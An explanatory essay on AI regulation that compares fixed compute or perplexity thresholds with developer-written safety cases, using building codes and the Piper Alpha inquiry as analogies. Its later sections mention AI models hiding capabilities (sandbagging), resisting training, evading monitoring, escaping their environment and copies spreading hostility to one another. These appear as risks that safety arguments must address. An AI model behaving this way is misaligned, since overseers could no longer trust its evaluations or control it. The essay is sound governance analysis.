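# Bright-line thresholds and holistic safety cases as alternative routes to AI compliance

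## Fixed criteria, safety cases and regimes that offer both

A company can satisfy a safety regulator in two broad ways. It can meet a criterion that the regulator fixed in advance, or it can submit an argument, with evidence, that its product is safe enough. Some regimes allow only one of these. Others let the company choose, but usually require it to meet the fixed criterion if it has no convincing argument. Legislators must now choose among these designs for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, whose abilities in fields such as hacking and biology could contribute to large-scale harm.

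The simplest kind of fixed criterion is a *bright-line threshold*, such as a speed limit, which a product either meets or misses. In AI, the usual example is a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A set score on a test of dangerous knowledge would be another. An official can apply such a threshold without judging whether a particular product is dangerous, because whoever chose the number already made that judgment about products in general.

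With a *safety case*, the judgement comes back into the individual decision. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. They divide it into four parts and sketch what each might contain for an AI model:

- The objective is what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. In the sketch, the model must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
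- The argument is the set of claims that, taken together, imply that the system meets the objective. Here the developer claims that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because its abilities fall short of a list of red lines.
- The evidence supports those claims: test results, a report from outsiders who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, a record of how experts chose the red lines, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to the model's abilities.
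- The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. The sketch concerns a model that anyone with a free account can use, with a second AI system watching for misuse. It allows for a year of gains from better prompting and tools, and for some further training. Past that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. It still shows how a safety case differs from an ordinary compliance file. The developer carries the burden of proof, since reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. The conclusion must also concern outcomes, so a developer who proves that it ran the best available tests must still explain why the results mean the system is safe enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses "acceptably safe" in its definition,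 which allows for some remaining risk.

Safety cases are much older than frontier AI. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on AI safety cases. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that such rules made companies examine the safety of their systems as a whole. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also stresses that engineers should maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, though there is little empirical evidence either way.

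### A building code with two routes

Building codes show how the two kinds of proof can sit side by side. Australia has a National Construction Code (NCC), and the Australian Building Codes Board's *Part A2 Compliance with the NCC* explains that the only technical provisions a building must satisfy are its Performance Requirements, which describe results. The one on exits appears in the Board's *Part D1 Access and egress* (2022). Occupants must be able to evacuate safely, through exits whose number, position and size suit the distance people have to travel, their number and mobility, and the height and use of the building. It contains no figures. (The 2022 edition of the building code remains in force in South Australia until 30 April 2027, according to PlanSA's *State updates*.)

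A designer can satisfy this requirement without calculating anything about fire. For offices and shops, among other buildings, the Board's *Part D2 Provision for escape* (2022) requires every point on a floor to be within 20 metres of an exit, or of a spot where people can head in different directions to two exits, one of them no more than 40 metres away. Such provisions are called "Deemed-to-Satisfy", and the Board likens them to a recipe book. The drafters settled the argument for each distance once for a whole class of buildings, using an assumption about how far people can reasonably travel. The distances vary with the circumstances. In hospital areas where patients may be unable to walk, people must have a choice of two exits within 12 metres. In open spectator stands, where smoke is unlikely to build up, the limit is 60 metres.

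Suppose an architect places the stairs of an upper-floor office where they suit the floor plan, leaving one corner 28 metres from the only exit. The design misses the fixed criterion. The architect can move the stairs or ask a fire safety engineer to prepare a Performance Solution, the code's term for a design that meets the requirement in its own way. The engineer must show that the available safe egress time exceeds the required safe egress time. The available time runs from ignition until conditions become intolerable. The Board's *Fire Safety Verification Method Standard* (2022) sets that point, in a large room, at visibility below 10 metres or heat exposure above a set dose. The required time is how long people need to get out. *How performance-based egress solutions help maintain the integrity of building designs*, in the trade magazine Building Design+Construction, divides it into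 the time until the alarm, the time before people start to move, and the movement itself.

Suppose the alarm sounds 60 seconds after ignition, people take 90 seconds to react, and they walk at one metre per second. Ignoring queues at the door, someone in the far corner, 28 metres away, needs 60 + 90 + 28 = 178 seconds to get out. If smoke cuts visibility to the limit at 300 seconds, they have 122 seconds to spare.

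The design must also be at least as safe as one that follows the Deemed-to-Satisfy provisions. An identical office with a 20-metre walk would leave people 130 seconds to spare, so the architect's design falls eight seconds short. The engineer might close the gap with detectors that sound the alarm 15 seconds sooner. The Australian Building Codes Board says it uses this comparison because the Performance Requirements are qualitative and the code contains no specific safety targets. The fixed provisions are therefore the benchmark even for designs that depart from them. The engineer must also work through every relevant scenario from a list of twelve, including a fire that blocks an escape route and the failure of a key part of the fire safety system.

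Under the Board's *Performance Solution Process Handbook* (2024), the engineer agrees a brief with the building's stakeholders, carries out the analysis, checks the results against criteria from the brief, and writes a final report that lists any conditions on the design. This process includes all four parts of a safety case. Safe evacuation is the objective, the comparison of times is the argument, the fire modelling is the evidence, and the conditions define the scope. An approving authority then decides whether to approve the design. The Handbook warns designers against asking that authority for help with the solution, since this would give it a conflict of interest.

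The 20-metre limit is an example of a *fixed route* to compliance, and the engineer's calculation is an example of an *argued route*. A regime that lets the regulated party choose between them is a *two-route regime*. If the authority rejects the calculation and the engineer cannot repair it, the architect has to move the stairs. Fixed requirements that apply when nobody makes an argument, or when the argument fails, are the *strict default*. Some parts of the code have no strict default. For example, no Deemed-to-Satisfy provision covers the use of lifts in an evacuation, so a designer who wants to allow it can comply only by the argued route.

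### Three jobs for a threshold

People use the word "threshold" for at least three different things, and much confusion about AI rules comes from mixing them.

A threshold can determine which developers a duty applies to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses thresholds, such as training compute or number of users, that determine which companies must disclose information or undergo outside assessment. It calls such thresholds imperfect but necessary.

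Meeting a threshold can also be enough to fulfil a duty. An architect who stays within the 20-metre limit, for example, has done all that the code requires on travel distance.

A threshold can instead trigger safeguards. Under the same Australian code, an office building with an effective height of more than 25 metres needs at least two exits from each storey, because fire brigades' ladders and rescue equipment work only up to about that height. Exceeding 25 metres doesn't breach the code, and a building below that height isn't necessarily safe.

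A numerical threshold can be good enough for selecting models to review but unfit for deciding which models are safe. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes training compute as at best an initial filter, since a small model may have harmful capabilities and a large one may have only benign ones. If compute only selects models for closer review, a harmless large model takes up some of its developer's and reviewers' time. A dangerous small model escapes review, which is worse, but nobody has declared it safe. If falling below the same threshold were enough to satisfy a developer's duty, so that any model below it counted as safe, the regulator would in effect be certifying the dangerous small model.

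A threshold set for one purpose can also be used for another without being changed. Developers often set a level of ability at which they will add safeguards. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, similar levels become the core of the argument that a model is safe, because the model has not reached them. Buhl and colleagues recognise that a developer who argues this way must also justify the thresholds and explain why a system below them is safe enough to release, since showing that it followed its own policy is not enough.

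An argument that a duty does not apply can similarly be confused with an argument that it has been fulfilled. The exit distances in the Australian code do not apply inside a flat. An owner who shows that a room belongs to a flat is therefore exempt from the 20-metre limit, but has not shown whether anyone could get out of the room in a fire. The drafters had safety reasons for the exemption, including that residents know the layout and that flats are small, but the owner does not have to prove them. Under a Performance Solution, the duty still applies and the designer shows that the building fulfils it.

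An AI developer can argue that a rule doesn't cover its model, or that the model is safe. If the first argument succeeds, the developer is freed from the duty and any reporting that comes with it, whereas a developer that shows its model is safe remains regulated and must stay within the scope stated in its safety case. The EU AI Act, for instance, lets developers argue that a model shouldn't be covered even though it meets the compute threshold. The threshold creates a *rebuttable presumption*, a legal conclusion that follows automatically from a fact unless the affected party proves otherwise.

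### Developers' own thresholds, and three open questions

AI developers also set their own thresholds in *frontier safety policies*, their published rules for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Most of these policies rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research group that first proposed such policies, counted twelve developers with a policy in December 2025, nine of which used capability thresholds.

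Capability thresholds have also entered regulation. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess these thresholds, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum regards capability thresholds as a compromise because they track danger more closely than compute does, and developers can measure capabilities more easily than they can estimate the probability and size of a harm. A policy based on capability thresholds covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system. Some developers also publish a *risk report*, which assesses the overall risk from their models and the measures that reduce it.

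Whether frontier AI should have a two-route regime depends largely on three questions, which are all easier to answer about a fire exit than about an AI model.

Safety cases need reviewers who can judge their arguments. Fire engineers and the officials who check their work share a method that uses quantities anyone can measure, such as visibility and walking distance. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the methodology for AI safety cases was still at an early stage, and that neither developers nor regulators had yet built the capacity to review them properly.

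An architect whose safety argument is rejected can move the stairs. An AI developer whose argument is rejected needs an equally definite fallback, whether extra safeguards, a delay or no release, and someone has to choose it in advance.

AI capability thresholds may be less suited to serve as the fixed route than the Deemed-to-Satisfy provisions for buildings. Those provisions grew out of older state and territory regulations, and the Australian Building Codes Board describes them as a commonly accepted benchmark that is regularly updated to reflect experience. Capability thresholds are only a few years old. Competent assessors may well disagree on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help, whereas two competent people with a tape measure will agree on whether a desk stands within 20 metres of an exit.

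## The case for fixed thresholds

A developer may commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run before it knows what the model will be able to do. If the law attaches duties to models above a stated amount of training compute, the developer can tell before training whether they will apply, because its engineers can estimate the compute. Under a law that requires only that a model be acceptably safe, the developer has to wait for a reviewer's verdict. This predictability is one of the main arguments that supporters of bright lines make. It helps small companies most, since a start-up far below the threshold can tell without a lawyer that the duties don't apply.

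A fixed threshold also treats developers equally. Two companies with the same figure get the same result, whereas a safety case may fare better when a rich company with a large safety team writes it. Enforcement is simple, because an inspector can check a compute figure against records of which chips ran and for how long. The inspector doesn't need to understand the model as well as its developers do, which would be difficult for a government office.

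A company that has just paid for a model, and whose competitors are about to release theirs, has a strong incentive to conclude that the remaining risk is small enough. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) say that deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable helps protect against such motivated reasoning. US aviation regulators do this: a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. But a fixed number helps only if the company can't manipulate the measurement. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates, and they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle a decision alone. This is one reason to set the threshold in a quantity such as compute, which leaves less room for judgement.

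### How often a rule applies

Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist, set out the classic analysis of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow distinguishes the two by when officials decide what the law requires. With a rule, the lawmaker works out which speeds are too dangerous once, before anyone drives. With a standard, a court does so afterwards, case by case, and drivers have to guess what it will decide.

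Rules therefore take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so the argument for a rule is stronger the more often a law applies to similar cases. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how crude the law is. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like. The Australian exit distances, for example, differ between hospital areas and spectator stands.

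Some invented figures show what this implies for frontier AI. Suppose a good rule costs $10 million to research and write, and $10,000 to apply to each model. A standard costs $1 million to write and $310,000 to apply to each model, mostly in experts' time. The rule costs $9 million more at the start but saves $300,000 per model, so it pays for itself after 30 models. In December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with a frontier safety policy. If each releases four models a year, a rule that lasts a year would cover 48 models and be cheaper than the standard. If the technology changes so fast that officials must research the rule afresh every six months, each version would cover only 24 models, and the standard would be cheaper.

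Having few developers and a fast-moving technology both weaken the case for fixed rules. Another advantage of standards in Kaplow's analysis is that they become more specific as decisions accumulate. Once a reviewer has ruled on a few safety cases, later applicants have precedents to follow, though precedents also become outdated in a fast-moving field.

Defenders of bright lines have two good replies. First, the example assumes that $310,000 buys a competent review, but Buhl and colleagues found in 2024 that regulators had not yet built the capacity for one, so a standard is not as cheap as the example implies. Second, the figure of 48 is too low when a threshold is used to determine which models the law covers. That threshold applies to every model that anyone trains, and there are thousands of these, nearly all harmless. Kaplow's reasoning supports a rule for sorting them, but gives much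 less support to a rule for deciding whether the few dozen models at the frontier are safe.

### Why training compute became the usual line

Within a few years, lawmakers chose compute as the test for which models their rules would cover. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024 and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which also had a compute threshold, that same year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

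Scaling laws are the first reason to base thresholds on training compute. As developers train models with more compute, data and parameters, the models' prediction errors fall smoothly, and their practical abilities also grow, though in less predictable jumps. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, adds several practical advantages. Training any model requires compute, and the amount is a number that developers can estimate beforehand and outsiders can verify afterwards. Because frontier training costs millions of dollars, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms.

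No rival criterion has all of these properties. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to critics written after Newsom's veto, considers the main alternatives. Regulators can count a model's users only after its release, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would catch some dangerous models that a compute line misses, but it would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, and many start-ups couldn't afford them. The article instead proposes that developers test every model above the line and that officials restrict only those the tests show to be dangerous. If one generation of models proves harmless, officials can raise the line.

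This is why defenders such as the Frontier Model Forum insist on calling compute a filter. The journal article describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and Koessler and colleagues say that it should not be used to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Transformer calls it foolish to let compute alone determine whether a company may release a model. The main weakness of such a filter is that it can miss small models that are dangerous.

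### When the proxy stops working

Such models should become more common. According to estimates in the journal article, better algorithms contribute as much every nine months as a doubling of training compute. After 27 months, a developer could match a model that once needed 10^25 operations with about an eighth as many, far below the EU's threshold. If the compute used to train notable models kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as it did between 2010 and May 2024, the largest training runs would grow more than twentyfold over the same period. A fixed threshold would cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier while missing small ones with the abilities that worried its drafters.

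Evidence from December 2026 suggests that frontier models can already fall under a fixed compute threshold. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations, and often considerably fewer. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. Even so, the models it does cover do not exceed the 10^26 threshold in California's Senate Bill 53.

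Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock describe the general problem in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024). Lawmakers often write rules in terms of a proxy because their actual goal is hard to specify. If the drafting is careless or the technology changes, the proxy doesn't match the goal, and people can comply fully with the rule without advancing that goal.

Companies can also deliberately design products to fall below a threshold while keeping much of the capability it was meant to restrict. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded set figures for both computing performance and the speed of their links to other chips. The threshold for link speed was 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that complied with the rule by reducing link speed to 400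 gigabytes per second while keeping the same computing performance. A year later the department dropped the criterion on links.

One remedy is to keep updating the threshold, and the journal article recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for doing so. Transformer suggests counting the compute a developer spends on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, or also covering models with capabilities similar to those above the threshold. It acknowledges that this is "a bit of a fudge", which is fair, because someone has to evaluate a small model to decide whether its capabilities are similar, and the threshold was supposed to save that work.

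### Regulating companies instead of models

Because compute thresholds become outdated, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should cover companies rather than individual models, using a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. A company that has already spent heavily on research can train a very capable model cheaply, so its total spending is a better guide to what it can do than the compute used for any single model. Some important risks also aren't tied to a particular model, such as thieves stealing a company's training methods or staff carelessly using an unreleased system internally.

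This objection is serious for thresholds based on models but weaker for bright lines in general, because annual spending is also a number that a company either exceeds or doesn't. Officials could read it from a company's accounts, and a spending threshold would still exempt small firms. However, it would miss a small company that copies a frontier lab's methods at a fraction of the cost. Senate Bill 53 combines a model threshold with a company threshold, reserving its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue of more than $500 million.

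Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal determines which companies are supervised, but leaves open the harder question of what those companies must do. A legislature could impose either fixed requirements or a duty to make a safety case. Some who favour fixed requirements want them to be absolute.

### Lines that no argument can move

In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI asks governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in all areas. The plan would also prohibit systems that can break out of the environment their developers run them in, and the use of AI to improve other AI at machine speed. A good safety case would not exempt a developer from these prohibitions.

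The reasoning is that one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a safe system delays its benefits, but if the reviewer wrongly accepts a superintelligent system that its developer can't control, there may be no opportunity to correct the error. Being right 99 times in 100 would be excellent in most fields but unacceptable here. Since nobody can yet show that reviewers of AI safety cases are anywhere near that reliable, a flat prohibition is arguably the cautious choice.

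These prohibitions are less clear-cut than they look. A ban on superintelligence targets the danger directly, while a compute threshold targets only a proxy for it, but officials can't measure superintelligence before someone has built it. AI already writes much of the code at leading labs, so a ban on AI that improves AI has to separate ordinary assistance from the kind it prohibits. ControlAI's plan therefore adds a licensing system with compute thresholds, and would require companies to give a valid safety justification before deploying certain systems whose capabilities they can't bound in advance.

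A narrower rule can be a bright line. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it had waited, but that check would not cover what its staff must learn during the 14 days.

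### A limit on how well models predict text

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits that the whole industry would share. Developers would place evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Altman added that the limits could rise as human capabilities grow and confidence in safety measures increases. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a limit can constrain developers for years before anyone raises it, though much depends on who decides when to raise it.

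Altman and Brockman pointed to perplexity as a yardstick, which OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods in modern AI draw on abilities that come from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well the model has learned to predict. The model reads a text it hasn't seen before and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It does well if it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next.

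Suppose the test consists of two tokens, and a model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and its square root, 1/4, is the typical probability per token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gives both tokens a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second, and call it log-perplexity or pretraining loss.

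According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (lower scores are better). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that developers agree on a first capability limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay below it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

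Models could reach such a limit soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted trends to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with more than two and a half years at the old one. In Kaplow's terms, this is a rule that may need to be reconsidered after very few uses.

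Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a bright line. A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with fewer operations, which defeats a compute threshold, but the improvement still shows up in the loss. Perplexity is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 80 on a passage. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other splits it into 125, its loss per token is 0.64, which breaches a limit of 0.70. Developers could avoid this by dividing by the number of characters instead. They would also need a common test, since OpenAI's figures come from its own private code.

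### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The most damaging objection is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

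Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress isn't reflected in perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. But the estimate comes from a period without a cap, and companies under one would have a strong incentive to put more effort into the stages it doesn't cover.

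Kaplan's second drawback is gaming. A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable, at almost no cost. His third is that if the limit applies only to pretraining, companies will do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights another of Anthropic's worries, that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

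Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the actual danger than loss does, but they are harder to measure precisely, so including them would sacrifice some of the simplicity that made the limit attractive.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share most of these concerns but still support a cap. They think a cap is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it uses a concrete metric. Their example of gaming is a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some tokens a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once. To catch subtler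 ones, Larsen and colleagues want skilled auditors to read the training code and data and run extra training to bring out hidden abilities. A cap that needs such audits loses much of the advantage that an inspector needn't understand the model, although the auditors' task is still narrower than judging whether the model is safe.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that, under a cap, researchers would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the discoveries, could then advance very quickly, so Larsen and colleagues would limit that research too. They also want a reasonable third party to adjudicate the cap. Pachocki's proposal names no one for that role, and whoever took it on would need to judge more than a model's perplexity, because Pachocki wants developers to have agreed, by the time anyone first uses models that reach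 the next perplexity range, on how to test those models' safety cases.

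## The case for a full safety argument

A cap on compute or perplexity covers only the dangers its drafters anticipated, and someone still has to judge whether a model below the cap is safe. Supporters of safety cases want the developer to make that judgement and then defend it to a reviewer.

### The Piper Alpha inquiry

Britain's nuclear industry already used safety cases when a disaster in the North Sea led to their adoption in offshore oil and gas. On 6 July 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform started fires that killed 167 people. In Hansard (1990), the record of Britain's parliamentary debates, the energy secretary summarises the conclusions of Lord Cullen's public inquiry. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found faults, and prosecutors had won a case against its operator, Occidental, over some of them. But the inspections had paid too little attention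 to how Occidental managed safety. Senior managers were too easily satisfied that all was well, and they had not prepared the crew for a major emergency. An opposition MP added that the automatic fire pumps were on manual control that night. A platform could comply with a rule requiring automatic pumps and still be unprotected in a fire if someone had switched them to manual.

Cullen recommended that operators write a safety case for each installation, covering the company's safety management, the control of major hazards, a temporary refuge and the means of escape. No new installation could start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Previously, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), one rigid set of regulations had applied to all installations. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, dates the new regime to 31 May 1993. Cullen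 wanted most regulations to set goals, though he expected some detailed rules would still be necessary.

### Why put the burden on the developer

In 2024 several groups of researchers proposed something similar for AI. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) would have regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of harm and require developers to prove that they stay below it. Its illustrative limits range from 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that catches society unprepared to 1 in 100,000 for a security crisis caused by AI-enabled biological weapons. Such a limit is a fixed number, like a compute threshold, but it applies to the harm itself, so more efficient algorithms don't make it obsolete. However, nobody can measure the probability directly, so the developer has to argue for an estimate.

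Developers are in the best position to make the safety argument for their own systems because they chose the training data and saw what went wrong during development. A regulator has to acquire that knowledge before it can write detailed rules, and Buhl and colleagues point out that some of it is hard to pass on even when the law requires developers to report it.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a weapon, and the results are ambiguous. Under a rule that restricts only models proven to have a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model. If the developer has to make a safety case, the same results keep the model off the market.

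A safety case can also cover hazards that no official thought to put on a list. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a survey of researchers' views, Joshua Clymer gives an example that he came across by thinking about safety cases. A future model might turn hostile to people, but too rarely for any test to show it. If one copy turned hostile and told all the others whatever had persuaded it, they might soon all be hostile. Clymer suggests running a variety of models that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. A test score for dangerous knowledge would not reveal this problem, and a rule written before anyone had thought of it would not require this remedy.

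Buhl and colleagues add that rules can lock in poor methods. If a regulation prescribes a particular test, developers must keep running it even after researchers discover its flaws, and they gain nothing by inventing a better one. With a safety case, they can use the better test as soon as they can explain why it is better.

The other claimed benefit is that writing an argument down exposes its gaps. The evidence is mostly testimony, some of it from people who have tried it. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman recounts that his team had worked on safety cases for more than two years, including detailed ones for hypothetical models. Writing about a model in use still changed the team's focus "quite dramatically", because they had to establish exactly what security and evidence they had.

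Buhl and colleagues think safety cases make most sense where good rules are hard to write, developers know much more than regulators, and the few companies involved can afford the work. All of this is likely to hold for frontier AI. Another condition is that the activity is highly dangerous. They are less sure about this one because experts disagree, but they find it hard to rule out for future systems. They don't claim that safety cases are always better than rules. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and so hard for outsiders to scrutinise.

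### When the argument should begin

Safety engineers at the University of York think most AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they object that AI safety cases mostly try to show, at release, that testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. For an AI model, those decisions would include whether to remove material on weapons from the training data, or whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people can't read. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) offer York's alternative, a balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) argument that covers the whole system, including the organisation and society around the model.

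York's criticism strengthens the case for starting the safety argument early. A reviewer who sees the argument before training can ask for different data, while one who receives it just before release can only approve it, refuse it or ask for safeguards on a finished model. But an early start would make the regulator's work harder, because the reviewer would need to follow each project for months.

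York also disagrees with Clymer's group about fixed rules. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) want regulators to turn safety cases into hard standards where they can. Their example is Anthropic's promise, at the time, to secure its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the models became able to survive and replicate on the internet. They see this rule as based on a short argument that a model is probably safe if it can't replicate by itself, or if its weights are secure and the company monitors it closely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that hard standards are static, while safety cases have to change with the system.

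Clymer and colleagues seem right that a rule can summarise an argument, as Australia's 20-metre limit does. But the summary leaves out the argument's assumptions. If copies of a model could do serious damage without ever replicating, the model would still count as safe under the rule. A reader of the full argument would be more likely to notice the problem.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

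Clymer and colleagues explain the main kinds of argument with a diamond and a possible robber. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby who can't walk. The AI equivalent is an *inability* argument, which says that the model couldn't cause the harm even without restrictions. The diamond is also safe if the robber is in jail. Similarly, a *control* argument says that the model might be capable of the harm, but monitoring and other restrictions prevent it. A *trustworthiness* argument relies on the robber's character or, for AI, on evidence that the model behaves as intended even when it could do otherwise. In a *deference* argument, the owner relies on the word of a security manager, and an AI adviser would fill the manager's role.

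They expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models improve. They also rated sixteen specific arguments on practicality, the strength of evidence they could provide, and how well they would work on very powerful systems. None received full marks on all three.

### Building an inability argument

Suppose a company wants to offer a model to anyone with an account, and a reviewer worries about attacks on public infrastructure. The company claims that the model can't enable someone without technical expertise to break into a water utility's control system. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how to divide such a claim into parts that evidence can support. Clymer and colleagues list the assumptions that connect these parts.

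The company first has to identify the attacks that matter. AISI describes each attack by its attacker, method and target, and recommends testing the easiest harmful ones, since a model that fails at those will very probably fail at harder ones. The company therefore needs a *red team* (a group that looks for ways to cause harm) that is about as skilled as real attackers. The red team will miss some methods. For example, outsiders may build better *scaffolding*, software that lets a model use tools and work through a problem in stages.

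Nobody can test the model on a real water utility, so the company needs safe substitutes. AISI suggests capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Experts or experiments must then establish that a model that fails the exercises would also fail in a real attack. If the exercises leave out a shortcut available in real systems, a model could fail them and still succeed in a real attack.

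Next, the company has to show that the model fails even with help. One success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it poorly. Clymer and colleagues recommend *fine-tuning*, or further training, on solutions written by people. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability. But the training can fall short if there are too few examples or if the model would succeed by a different method from the one in the examples. A sufficiently advanced model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or resist the training.

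Finally, the model must remain incapable for as long as the safety case applies, so the case needs a margin of safety. Suppose experts judge that the real attack is as difficult as an exercise that takes a skilled professional eight hours, and the model can complete exercises of up to half an hour. The company forecasts that better scaffolding could double that length during the year its case covers. The model would then reach one hour, still well below eight. Now suppose its successor can already complete four-hour exercises. The same doubling would bring it to eight hours, so the argument would fail. A bright line at eight hours would pass both models, because both are below it on the day of release.

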